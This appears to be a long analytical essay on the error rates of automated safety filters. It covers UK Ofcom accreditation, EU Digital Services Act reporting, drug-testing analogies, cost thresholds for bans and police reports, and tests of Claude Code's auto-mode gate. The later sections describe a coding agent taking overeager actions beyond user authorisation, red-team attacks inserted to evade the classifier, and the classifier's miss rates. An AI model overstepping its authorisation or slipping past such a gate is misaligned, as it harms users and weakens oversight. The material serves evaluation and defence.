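Some developers never see the data their tool was trained on or the content it judges. They can ask to be excused from the objectives on bias, data processing and comparison with human judgement. If Ofcom accepts the reason, it leaves those objectives out of the score. Privacy-protecting tools can therefore still be accredited, but possibly without anyone having compared their output with an expert's.

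### Why Ofcom fixed no error rate and runs no tests

Ofcom says it kept the standards general so that they could apply to both terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Many abuse images are already on lists of known files, whereas judging whether a video promotes terrorism or reports on it can require much more context. A single limit for both would probably be too lax for file matching or unattainable for terrorism classifiers, but that is a reason to set several limits rather than none.

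An error rate means little without knowing what data the tool was tested on. In its original proposal of December 2024, Ofcom considered following the audit with independent performance testing, in which it or a third party would run all tools of the same category on the same data. It dropped this stage from its advice. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now on legal, technical and cost grounds. Developers therefore test their own tools or hire someone to do it, and the assessor reviews the documentation.

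Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated what the alternatives would cost. It drew on 24 interviews with government departments, other regulators, technology firms, civil society organisations and people who run similar schemes, and on seven survey responses about costs.

| | First year | Each later year of accreditation |
|---|---|---|
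| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent testing makes the first year about five times as expensive. Most of the money would go on secure computers and lawful access to test data, because very few organisations are allowed to handle child abuse images. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each period and warned that the extra stage might deter some of them, although it would give independent evidence of how the tools perform.

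Even £9.3 million is small for a scheme whose tools could scan private messages across a whole country, so cost seems a weaker reason for leaving the tests out than the difficulty of legally obtaining and storing the images. That difficulty is real, but developers must also find a lawful way to test their tools, or they would have no false positive and miss rates to submit.

### The objections

Ofcom received more than 800 responses to its consultation, according to its annual report for 2025 (Ofcom, 2026). Of these, 782 came through an Open Rights Group campaign supporting end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The responses most relevant to accuracy were fewer and more technical.

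The National Crime Agency wanted test sets with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal material, and thought that testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust. Videntifier, which makes matching software, suggested specific industry databases. Ofcom declined to require either. It agreed that real services carry mostly harmless content and that a good test set should probably reflect this. But it argued that if it prescribed a database, it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly or processed the data to improve the score.

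This is a weak defence of the audit. A developer that would cheat on a prescribed database can cheat at least as easily on one it chose itself, and can also choose an easy one. Ofcom's point instead supports having somebody else run the test, which is the stage Ofcom left out.

Another respondent questioned what counts as a correct answer. A classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label a request for abuse images as benign because it was not designed to detect such requests. Whether that is a miss depends on the tool's assigned task, so a single set of labels could unfairly penalise specialised tools. Testing each tool on its stated task would solve this, and the application form asks developers which offences their tool detects.

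X, the social media company, asked for continuous evaluation on its own platform instead of tests for hypothetical services. Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and others wanted a human rights impact assessment as part of accreditation, and several respondents wanted the same for data protection. Ofcom gave similar answers to all of them. When it accredits a tool, it doesn't yet know which service will have to use it, so it will consider these questions, including whether independent testing on the platform is appropriate, when it decides whether to issue a notice.

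That division is legally reasonable, since scanning public posts and private messages raises quite different questions. But it means the evidence of accuracy closest to what users will experience comes last, and only if Ofcom asks for it.

Cyacomb, a maker of detection software, argued that Ofcom could accredit file matching in general instead of each product. Ofcom refused, partly because of the Act's wording and partly because it thought each developer should have to show that its product works. Ofcom is right about this, because two products can use the same technique with different thresholds and lists of files, and have very different error rates.

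Cyacomb also asked how much a tool could change before it lost its accreditation. Ofcom deferred this question until it sets up the scheme. In its study, PUBLIC suggested accrediting a specific version of a tool, so that a significantly updated tool would need new accreditation before Ofcom could require its use. The study also mentioned a proposal for accreditation to last four years. That is far too long for a classifier that people keep trying to evade, though it may suit a stable file-matching program.

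General standards also have a legal weakness. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) discusses Ofcom's separate proposals for its codes of practice, which also described how companies should evaluate detection tools without giving concrete parameters. Smith points out that duties to detect and block content affect freedom of expression, so human rights law requires them to be clear and certain. The minimum standards are open to a similar complaint because they rely heavily on general words such as "sufficiently" and "comprehensive". The American standard for DNA software had the same fault, and laboratories could comply with it while testing poorly. Ofcom's questions go further than that standard because they describe what weak and strong evidence look like.

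### Where accreditation stands

The standards came into force in September 2026, but Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by 16 November (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom had said that it could consider developing an accreditation scheme only once the standards were out. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and taking a tool through it another 4 to 9. If work began in September and those estimates hold, the first accredited tool should appear between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028.

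Until then Ofcom cannot order any company to use a particular tool. The standards apply only to tools that Ofcom imposes, not to filters that an AI company or a social network chooses for itself, however severe the consequences.

Ofcom's other new rules rest on a different part of the Act, so the tools involved don't need accreditation, even though a wrong result could get someone permanently banned. The rules, finalised in November, would oblige large platforms to detect child abuse images in public posts, including images that nobody has seen before. All platforms that host users' content would have to permanently ban adults they discover sharing such material, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

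Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images.

### Accuracy reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires intermediary services, which transmit or store what their users provide, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The Act does not approve moderation tools, but companies that use automated ones must describe them and their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Small companies are mostly exempt. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which can reveal, for example, that a filter is much less accurate in Maltese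 than in English.

The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define an indicator of accuracy, so a company has wide latitude in how it measures accuracy. The filter in the earlier example flags 4,080 users, about 4,000 of them harmless. If 5% of the harmless users appeal and every appeal succeeds, the company reverses 200 of its 4,080 decisions and could report an error rate of 4.9%, even though about 98% of its flags were wrong. That figure would be an accurate count of reversals but a very poor estimate of errors, because most of the wrongly flagged users never appealed.

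The same company could instead report the filter's 0.4% false positive rate or its 99.6% overall accuracy, so a reader can compare two companies' reports only if both explain how they got their figures.

How much of an AI company's filtering Article 15 covers depends on the feature. If a user publishes a chatbot conversation at a public link, the company stores and displays it at the user's request, which fits the definition of hosting fairly easily. A refusal in a private chat is harder to classify. The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, but the model writes the answer, so a filter on that answer checks the company's own product. A company could therefore report on the public links and leave out the classifiers that most of its users encounter. Accuracy figures for shared conversations would also be weak evidence of how well those classifiers work,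 since they process different content and may apply different policies.

National regulators enforce Article 15, together with the European Commission for the largest services, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The largest services must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act. But a company that truthfully reports a very high error rate still complies with Article 15, so the pressure to improve has to come from readers of the report or from the Act's other duties, which include giving users reasons for a decision and a way to complain.

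### Two tests and a physician

In 1986 President Reagan ordered US federal agencies to set up drug testing for employees in sensitive jobs. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* in 1988. Like a safety filter on a large service, these programs had to test many people, most of them innocent, with serious consequences for those who failed.

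The laboratory first runs a cheap, quick test on part of the employee's specimen. This is usually an immunoassay, which uses antibodies that attach to a drug or to the substances the body turns it into. Most specimens fall below the threshold, and the laboratory reports them as negative without further testing.

If a specimen reaches the threshold, the laboratory tests a fresh portion by a different method, normally mass spectrometry, to confirm the result. The instrument separates the substances, breaks up their molecules and identifies them by the masses of the pieces. The second test costs more and takes longer than the first, but it is much better at telling similar molecules apart. The guidelines set a threshold for each test. For the main breakdown product of cocaine in urine, the thresholds are 150 nanograms per millilitre for the first test and 100 for the second.

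A confirmed result goes to a medical review officer, a physician who must not have a conflict of interest with the laboratory. The physician contacts the employee and asks whether there is a legitimate medical explanation. Someone who takes prescribed amphetamine for attention deficit disorder will be positive on both tests, and both results will be correct. Once the physician verifies the prescription, they report a negative result to the employer. The collector also seals part of the specimen separately at the start, and the employee can have it tested at a second laboratory. If that laboratory doesn't find the drug, the physician cancels the result.

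The tests establish that a drug is present, and the physician decides whether its presence breaks the rules. More accurate tests would not remove the need for this review. The same distinction applies to filters. A classifier may correctly identify that a message discusses hacking, as it would with the recruiter's résumés, but the user may still have done nothing wrong.

### Why the second test must be independent

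The gain from a second check depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a company adds a second check to the filter in the earlier example, which flagged 80 violators and 4,000 harmless users. The second check correctly flags 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of harmless users.

If the second check's errors are independent of the filter's, it confirms the flags on 76 violators and 40 harmless users, and precision rises from 2% to about 66%. Now suppose half of the filter's false positives come from something that also triggers the second check, such as medical vocabulary. The second check then confirms all 2,000 of those flags and 1% of the other false positives, or 20. It still confirms 76 violators, but precision is less than 4%, even though the accuracy of both checks on paper is the same as before.

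Repeating an immunoassay would be a poor check on the first result. Some immunoassays for amphetamines also react to pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, and they will react to it again on a second run. Mass spectrometry works on a different principle, so it can normally tell the two apart.

A confirmatory test can share a weakness with the initial test even when it uses a different method. Around 1990, laboratories discovered that large amounts of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine could turn into methamphetamine inside the heated instrument used for the confirmatory test. These decongestants could also react with the antibodies in the initial test, so they could cause false positives on both. The government responded by requiring that a specimen also contain amphetamine, which the body produces from methamphetamine, to count as positive for methamphetamine. Laboratories had to test specimens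 with known contents to find this problem, because a description of the two methods would not have revealed it.

Checking a safety filter with a second language model trained on the same labels is more like repeating an immunoassay than confirming it with mass spectrometry. A person who sees the filter's verdict before reading the conversation isn't fully independent either. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the whole conversation instead of just the flagged message, and the reviewer would form a view before seeing the filter's score. The company would still have to measure how often the filter and the second check make the same mistake, for example by mixing harmless cases of known origin into the reviewers' queue.

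The drug testing scheme has similar requirements. Only certified laboratories may test specimens, and to gain certification they must analyse sets of specimens whose contents the government knows, correctly identifying at least 90% of the drugs and reporting no false positives. Federal agencies also mix blind samples in with their employees' specimens, generally equal to at least 3% of them, so the laboratory can't take special care with the samples.

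The second test covers only the cases the first one flagged, so it can remove false positives but cannot catch violations the first one missed. In the example, the filter missed 20 violators and the check wrongly cleared another 4. To find out how many violations go undetected, someone has to examine cases that the first test cleared.

### How the schemes compare

| | UK accreditation | EU Article 15 | US federal drug testing |
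|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The quality of the evidence about a tool, with a mandatory false positive rate but no limit on it | Accuracy and error, by indicators that the law leaves largely open | Drug levels against fixed thresholds, and laboratories' errors on known specimens |
| Who measures it | The developer or a tester it hires; Ofcom or its appointee grades the documents | The company that runs the tool | A certified laboratory, followed by a physician; the government tests the laboratories |
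| What happens if the standard is not met | Ofcom cannot require the tool, but companies may still use it | The company risks a fine for not reporting, but not for reporting a high error rate | The employee's result is negative or cancelled; a failing laboratory can lose its certification |

Only the drug testing scheme protects the person in each individual case. An employee whose specimen fails the first test gets a second test and a physician's review before anyone reports a result to the employer. UK accreditation assesses the tool in general, which is closer to what PCAST called foundational validity, and a user whose post an accredited tool wrongly removes has to rely on the complaints procedure. An Article 15 report comes out months after the decisions it covers.

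Drug testers have a large advantage because they can make a specimen with a known amount of cocaine and see whether a laboratory finds it. Testers of file-matching software can do nearly the same by altering a listed image and seeing whether the software still recognises it. Before testing a filter that looks for threats or dangerous intentions, people have to agree on which cases are violations, and sometimes they won't.

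## Matching the required proof to the consequence

PCAST let the acceptable error rate depend on context, and Ofcom set no rate. Any single figure would be too strict for some filters and far too lax for others, since a coding agent that has to try a different command loses seconds, while a person wrongly reported to the police may lose months. But a rough estimate of the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from failing to act is enough to work out how likely a filter must be to be right before it acts.

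### The ladder of consequences

| Consequence | What a mistake costs | How the mistake ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | Seconds or minutes of an agent's time | The agent finds another route or asks the user |
| Refused answer | A question that goes unanswered, or gets a weaker model's answer | The user rewords it or asks elsewhere |
| Warning | Worry, and a worse position if another flag follows | Often it doesn't, because few people would bother to appeal |
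| Suspension | Days of work | It expires, or the company lifts it |
| Permanent ban | The account and everything that depends on it | Only the company can reverse it |
| Report to police or a child-protection body | Possibly a search, an arrest or a criminal charge | The company cannot take it back |

Where mistakes have the least serious consequences, software design can limit the time they waste, even if the classifier malfunctions badly. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each action. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), if the agent still can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

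Small consequences can also build up into larger ones. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a plan in which ChatGPT can end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. The pause makes sense if each flag is new evidence, but a crime novelist who works on the same murder every evening may trigger the same error each time, in which case five flags provide little more evidence than one.

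Anthropic tells users that a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. It also lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A company that deliberately blocks a lot of harmless work needs both policies, or its most legitimate users will have the longest records of blocks.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is a violation. Let C_wrong be the cost of acting against someone harmless and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a violator, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the filter acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

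p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

The probability of a violation at which a filter should act depends only on the ratio of the harm from acting wrongly to the harm from missing a violation. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should act when a violation is more likely than not.

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that may delete someone's files. A wrongful block delays the agent by one minute while it finds another route, and a destructive command takes five hours (300 minutes) to repair. The filter should block whenever p, the probability that the command is destructive, exceeds 1/301, or about 0.3%. At that threshold, the filter could save time overall even if most of its blocks were mistakes.

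Now suppose the filter bans people for sending spam. A wrongful ban costs a freelancer $3,800 in lost work, and a spammer who keeps the account does $200 of damage before being caught another way. The threshold for a ban is 3,800/(3,800 + 200), or 95%. Any company that sets its threshold at 95% is in effect treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed spammer.

The p in the rule is the probability for the individual case, so a filter's overall precision isn't a substitute for it. Even if 95% of a filter's flags are correct overall, the most confident ones may be right 99% of the time and the least confident only 60%. If the rule requires a probability of 95%, the company shouldn't ban anyone based on the least confident flags.

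Engineers have long weighed errors this way. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, explains that Gmail's users mind losing a real email much more than deleting some spam. Google therefore tuned the filter to misclassify only 0.05% of good emails and accepted that 0.1% of spam would get through. In account recovery, letting a hacker in is the worse mistake, so the system should be strict even though it will sometimes turn away the owner. Bursztein recommends leaving the decision to a person when the stakes are high and the classifier's confidence is low.

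### Who sets the costs

A developer who uses Claude Code suffers most of the harm when the filter blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one, and has some control over the balance between these errors. They can switch auto mode off or add rules for actions that it must never allow. With bans, the company chooses the balance, but the harm falls mainly on the users it wrongly bans and the victims of the violators it misses.

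The harm a company suffers from its errors is a poor guide to the harm they do to other people. A wrongful ban may lose the company one subscription, whereas a missed violation that makes the news may lead to a lawsuit and a summons from a government minister. For violations of that kind, a company that considered only its own interests would ban people on weaker evidence than a neutral party would accept. No formula gives the right weighting of wrongful bans against misses, but a company can publish the probability of a violation it requires for each consequence, so that users and regulators can at least dispute it.

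Almost any suspicion can justify a block when the risk is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because C_miss is so large. If a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and answering a real violator does 1,000,000 units of expected harm, the filter should refuse once the probability that the user is a violator reaches about one in a million. A company in that position might reasonably block nearly every question about biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

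The same reasoning doesn't apply to bans, because C_miss should include only the harm that the ban would prevent and the block would not. If the filter is already refusing the violator's requests, a ban helps only against later attempts that would have got through. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these violators would later get a request through. C_miss is then 1,000 units instead of 1,000,000. If a wrongful ban does 10,000 units of harm, the required probability is 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

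That result depends heavily on how well the blocks hold. If 1 in 10 violators would eventually get through, the probability required for a ban falls to 9%, and the company would have an argument for banning many harmless biologists. It would do better to fix the filter first. It could also pause an account while someone reads the conversation, which limits the danger without permanently banning the user.

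### From a precision target to a maximum error rate

A company that wants 95% of its bans to be correct can work out how rarely its filter may flag harmless users. With P for the precision it wants, and b, s and f for the base rate, the share of violations caught and the false positive rate, the earlier formula for precision rearranges to

f ≤ s × b × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − b)).

In the running example, 1 user in 10,000 is a violator and the filter catches 80% of violators. For 95% precision, the false positive rate f must be at most 0.8 × 0.0001 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.9999), which is about 0.0000042, or 1 harmless user in 237,000. Among a million users, the filter would then flag 80 violators and at most about 4 harmless people. The example's false positive rate of 0.4% is about 950 times too high.

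Better detection barely relaxes the limit, since even a filter that caught every violator would have to keep its false positive rate to 1 in 190,000. The base rate matters much more. If 1 user in 1,000 were a violator, the limit would be about 1 in 23,700, so a company gains a lot by using the filter only where it has another reason for suspicion.

Proving that a filter meets such a limit is also very hard. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 237,000, a company would need to run about 711,000 independent harmless cases without an error. For most filters, the realistic solution is a second, independent check, as in two-step drug testing. If reviewers confirm 76 of the 80 violators, they can wrongly confirm only 4 of the 4,000 harmless users, or 1 in 1,000. That rate is still demanding for tired people reading ambiguous conversations, but a company can test whether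 its reviewers achieve it.

### Telling the police

OpenAI's published test for telling the police about a case is whether there is an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its investigators use structured criteria to decide whether a case meets the test, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company keeps the test flexible, so a case can meet it even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

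OpenAI adopted that flexibility some time after it decided not to tell the police about a user, a decision it came to regret. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. In February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

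O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time, but that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the killer's name, so the ban had prevented less than it appeared to.

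O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. That may be worthwhile, but the system had already flagged this account, and the mistake came afterwards, when people decided how to respond. One terrible case can't show that the newer criteria are better. They will also lead OpenAI to report people who would never have hurt anyone, and the letter doesn't estimate how many. OpenAI could apply the old and new criteria to the same sample of past flags to find out how many more people it would report, though it would be harder to learn how many of them were dangerous.

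Reporting someone to the police is the most severe consequence, but it doesn't always require the highest probability that the person is dangerous. If failing to prevent a killing is 99 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, the rule supports reporting anyone with more than a 1% chance of killing someone. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 people reported would be harmless. Whether 99 is the right number depends largely on what the police then do, since an armed arrest does much more harm than a conversation on the doorstep.

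A low threshold makes it more important to know p accurately. A company that thinks the probability is 1% when it is really 0.01% would report about 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimates. The company said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The first of its planned six-monthly safety reports is due in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't committed to including those figures.

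Rijo also describes a case OpenAI linked to in support of its claim. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government, and the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. He may have been dangerous, but his lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

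Anthropic also reports users, but Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, could find no published threshold for doing so. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, notes that Anthropic's support pages allow disclosure in an emergency that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". However, this is an exception to Anthropic's rules on answering government requests, not a standard for deciding when to call the police unprompted.

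Dellinger describes the arrest of a woman in Florida who told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company alerted the authorities. The woman faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary.

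One Friday in August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa, drawing on local reporting, writes that the company notified the police the following Tuesday morning. That is a long delay if the threat was imminent, though it is unclear when anyone at Anthropic first read the message. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, and The American Prospect criticised it for this.

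Officers who receive the whole conversation, including the model's replies, can check the company's judgement independently instead of largely having to take its word. A company confident enough to name someone to the police should be prepared to show them the evidence, subject to any applicable legal process.

### Matches and predictions

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than reports of planned violence. Anthropic (2026) gives the following figures for its reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026:

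| Grounds for the report | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known file | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained | 254 | 1.7% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The three categories Anthropic lists add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. For scale, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC over the same six months.

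A match can be wrong, because the list of known files may contain an error or two different images may produce similar fingerprints. But a company can measure both problems more directly than it can measure a classifier's mistakes about what an image shows. Reviewers at fal found that 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's new tool were right. If a classifier with that precision produced 2,018 reports without human review, about 565 would be mistakes. This is not an estimate of Anthropic's error rate. Anthropic doesn't give the precision of either method in these figures or say whether staff look at an image before reporting it.

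A classifier's prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a listed image, but it can justify a report at a lower probability because missing a new image probably does more harm. A new image may come from abuse that is still going on, so missing it could leave a child in danger, whereas the authorities may already know about the abuse in a listed one. Closing the account needs separate justification because it has different consequences from reporting, although OpenAI does both at once. If a classifier's prediction is the only evidence, a company could suspend the account, have a trained reviewer look at the image where the law allows, and make the ban permanent only if the reviewer confirms the prediction. The report should state whether it rests on a match, a prediction or a person's judgement, so that investigators know how much to rely on it.

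### Is it enough to beat a human?

Some developers would skip most of this arithmetic and ask only whether the filter does better than the person it replaces. Anthropic bases its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code on this kind of comparison. Without auto mode, the agent asks users to approve many of its actions, and they approve 97% of these requests, presumably often without much thought.

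Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a test environment, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, judging the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers stopped. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

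The gap is much too large to be chance, but the setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not hold for subtler ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it paid for the study and reported the results itself.

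A bigger gap is that the experiment produced no wrongful-block rate. A filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Whether auto mode is the better choice depends on both kinds of error, and we can use the cost rule to estimate how much the missing rate matters. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, and auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% more of the harmless commands than a person would. Per 10,000 commands, it prevents about 0.75 dangerous actions and adds about 40 wrongful blocks. That is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block sets users back a minute, a dangerous action only has to set them back an hour, and deleting a database sets them back far more. The calculation also leaves out the time users save by not having to approve everything.

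Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and a model graded the harm. The figures also don't show how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode.

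For an action that the agent can retry, it is reasonable to require that the filter outperform a human reviewer, counting both missed dangers and false alarms. The reviewer should also be a good one. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about something larger. It might be fairer to compare auto mode with a person who sees only the few riskiest commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

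The comparison with human reviewers is much less useful for bans and reports to the police. When a filter scans a million accounts, it does a job that no person did before. Without it, most of the harmless people it flags would have been left alone. If 98% of its flags were still wrong, showing that it makes fewer mistakes than a bored reviewer wouldn't justify banning or reporting them.

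## Measuring a filter's error rates

The cost rule gives a company the error rates it can tolerate. To find out whether a filter meets them, someone has to run it on cases with known answers, as the black-box studies did with fingerprint examiners. A sound test goes like this:

1. Write down the policy, with examples of what it allows and forbids.
2. Draw harmless cases at random from the traffic that the filter will judge.
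3. Collect real violations from incident records, user reports and searches of the traffic that the filter let through.
4. Hand part of both collections to someone outside the development team, who keeps it from the developers.
5. Have several people label every case independently, without seeing the filter's answer.
6. Freeze the filter, including its model, instructions, threshold and settings.
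7. Run it on the hidden cases and count the errors.
8. Publish the false positive rate and the miss rate separately, each with the number of cases and an interval.

Auto mode, the gate on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a good example. Anthropic has published both error rates, its tests follow some of these steps and skip others, and two outside groups have tested the gate with very different results.

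### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets an agent read files and take some other routine actions without a check. A classifier checks everything else. It is a language model whose written instructions are the policy. They contain more than twenty rules for blocking, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and interfering with other people's work. They also list some exceptions, and users can add their own rules. A company that adds rules is running a slightly different filter from the one Anthropic tested.

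The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives an immediate yes or no. If it allows the action, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The classifier therefore blocks an action only if both answers are to block. The second stage can remove false positives, but it can also add misses, and it can't correct the first stage's misses because it runs only when the first answer is to block.

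Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the classifier. But without the removed text, the classifier sometimes can't determine what a command will affect. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks one by its number, the classifier's input may not show whose job it is.

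### Choosing the cases

Anthropic used three sets of cases. It measured the false positive rate on the first, which contains 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's own employees. Real work is the right source of harmless cases, since developers who invent them tend to invent obviously harmless ones. But employees of an AI company aren't typical programmers. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it determined that the actions were harmless, or whether they include actions that skip the classifier. If many of them skipped it, the false positive rate among the actions the classifier judged is higher than the published rate.

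The second set contains 52 real violations, which Anthropic calls "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person has to notice. Violations that nobody noticed are missing from the set and are probably subtler, so the miss rate for all dangerous actions may well be higher than the rate for these 52.

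The third set contains 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data to outsiders. Artificial attempts are plentiful, so they give a precise miss rate, but only for artificial attempts.

Anthropic used the 52 real violations to tune the first stage and to decide how much of a session the classifier should see. This is a normal way to develop a filter, but a filter adjusted to do well on 52 cases will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

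Anthropic later arranged a better test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and hidden attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The article gives no new false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless work.

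A small team can follow the whole procedure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a classifier that sorts the tools available to an AI agent by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Three people independently labelled 120 tools. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions, then froze the instructions and tested the classifier on the other 100. It matched the people's full set of labels for 69 tools and their main label for 90. The set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so these figures describe hard cases rather than the average tool.

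### From error counts to intervals

Anthropic publishes percentages without intervals. Its final percentages imply 40, 9 and 57 errors, and the last column below gives 95% intervals for those counts.

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real violations | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
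| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives, even though it used the same model and input as the first, so a second check can evidently be useful without being independent. But the second stage also let through violations that the first had caught, and the miss rate on real violations more than doubled. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's permission.

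Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action themselves. That seems right, but the figure is very uncertain because it comes from 9 misses in 52 violations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. If the true miss rate were 8%, a test of this size would produce nine or more misses only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would be about as rare. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result, so the test can't distinguish a gate that misses one dangerous action in twelve from one that misses nearly one in three.

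The first-stage figure of 6.6% can't be a simple count out of 52, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases, but it doesn't explain the figure. If it averaged runs, the 17% may also be an average, in which case nine misses is only the nearest whole number. Averaging wouldn't make the interval much narrower, because there would still be only 52 different violations.

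A confidence interval for an error rate reflects only the chance variation in which cases ended up in the test, not wrong labels or violations that nobody noticed.

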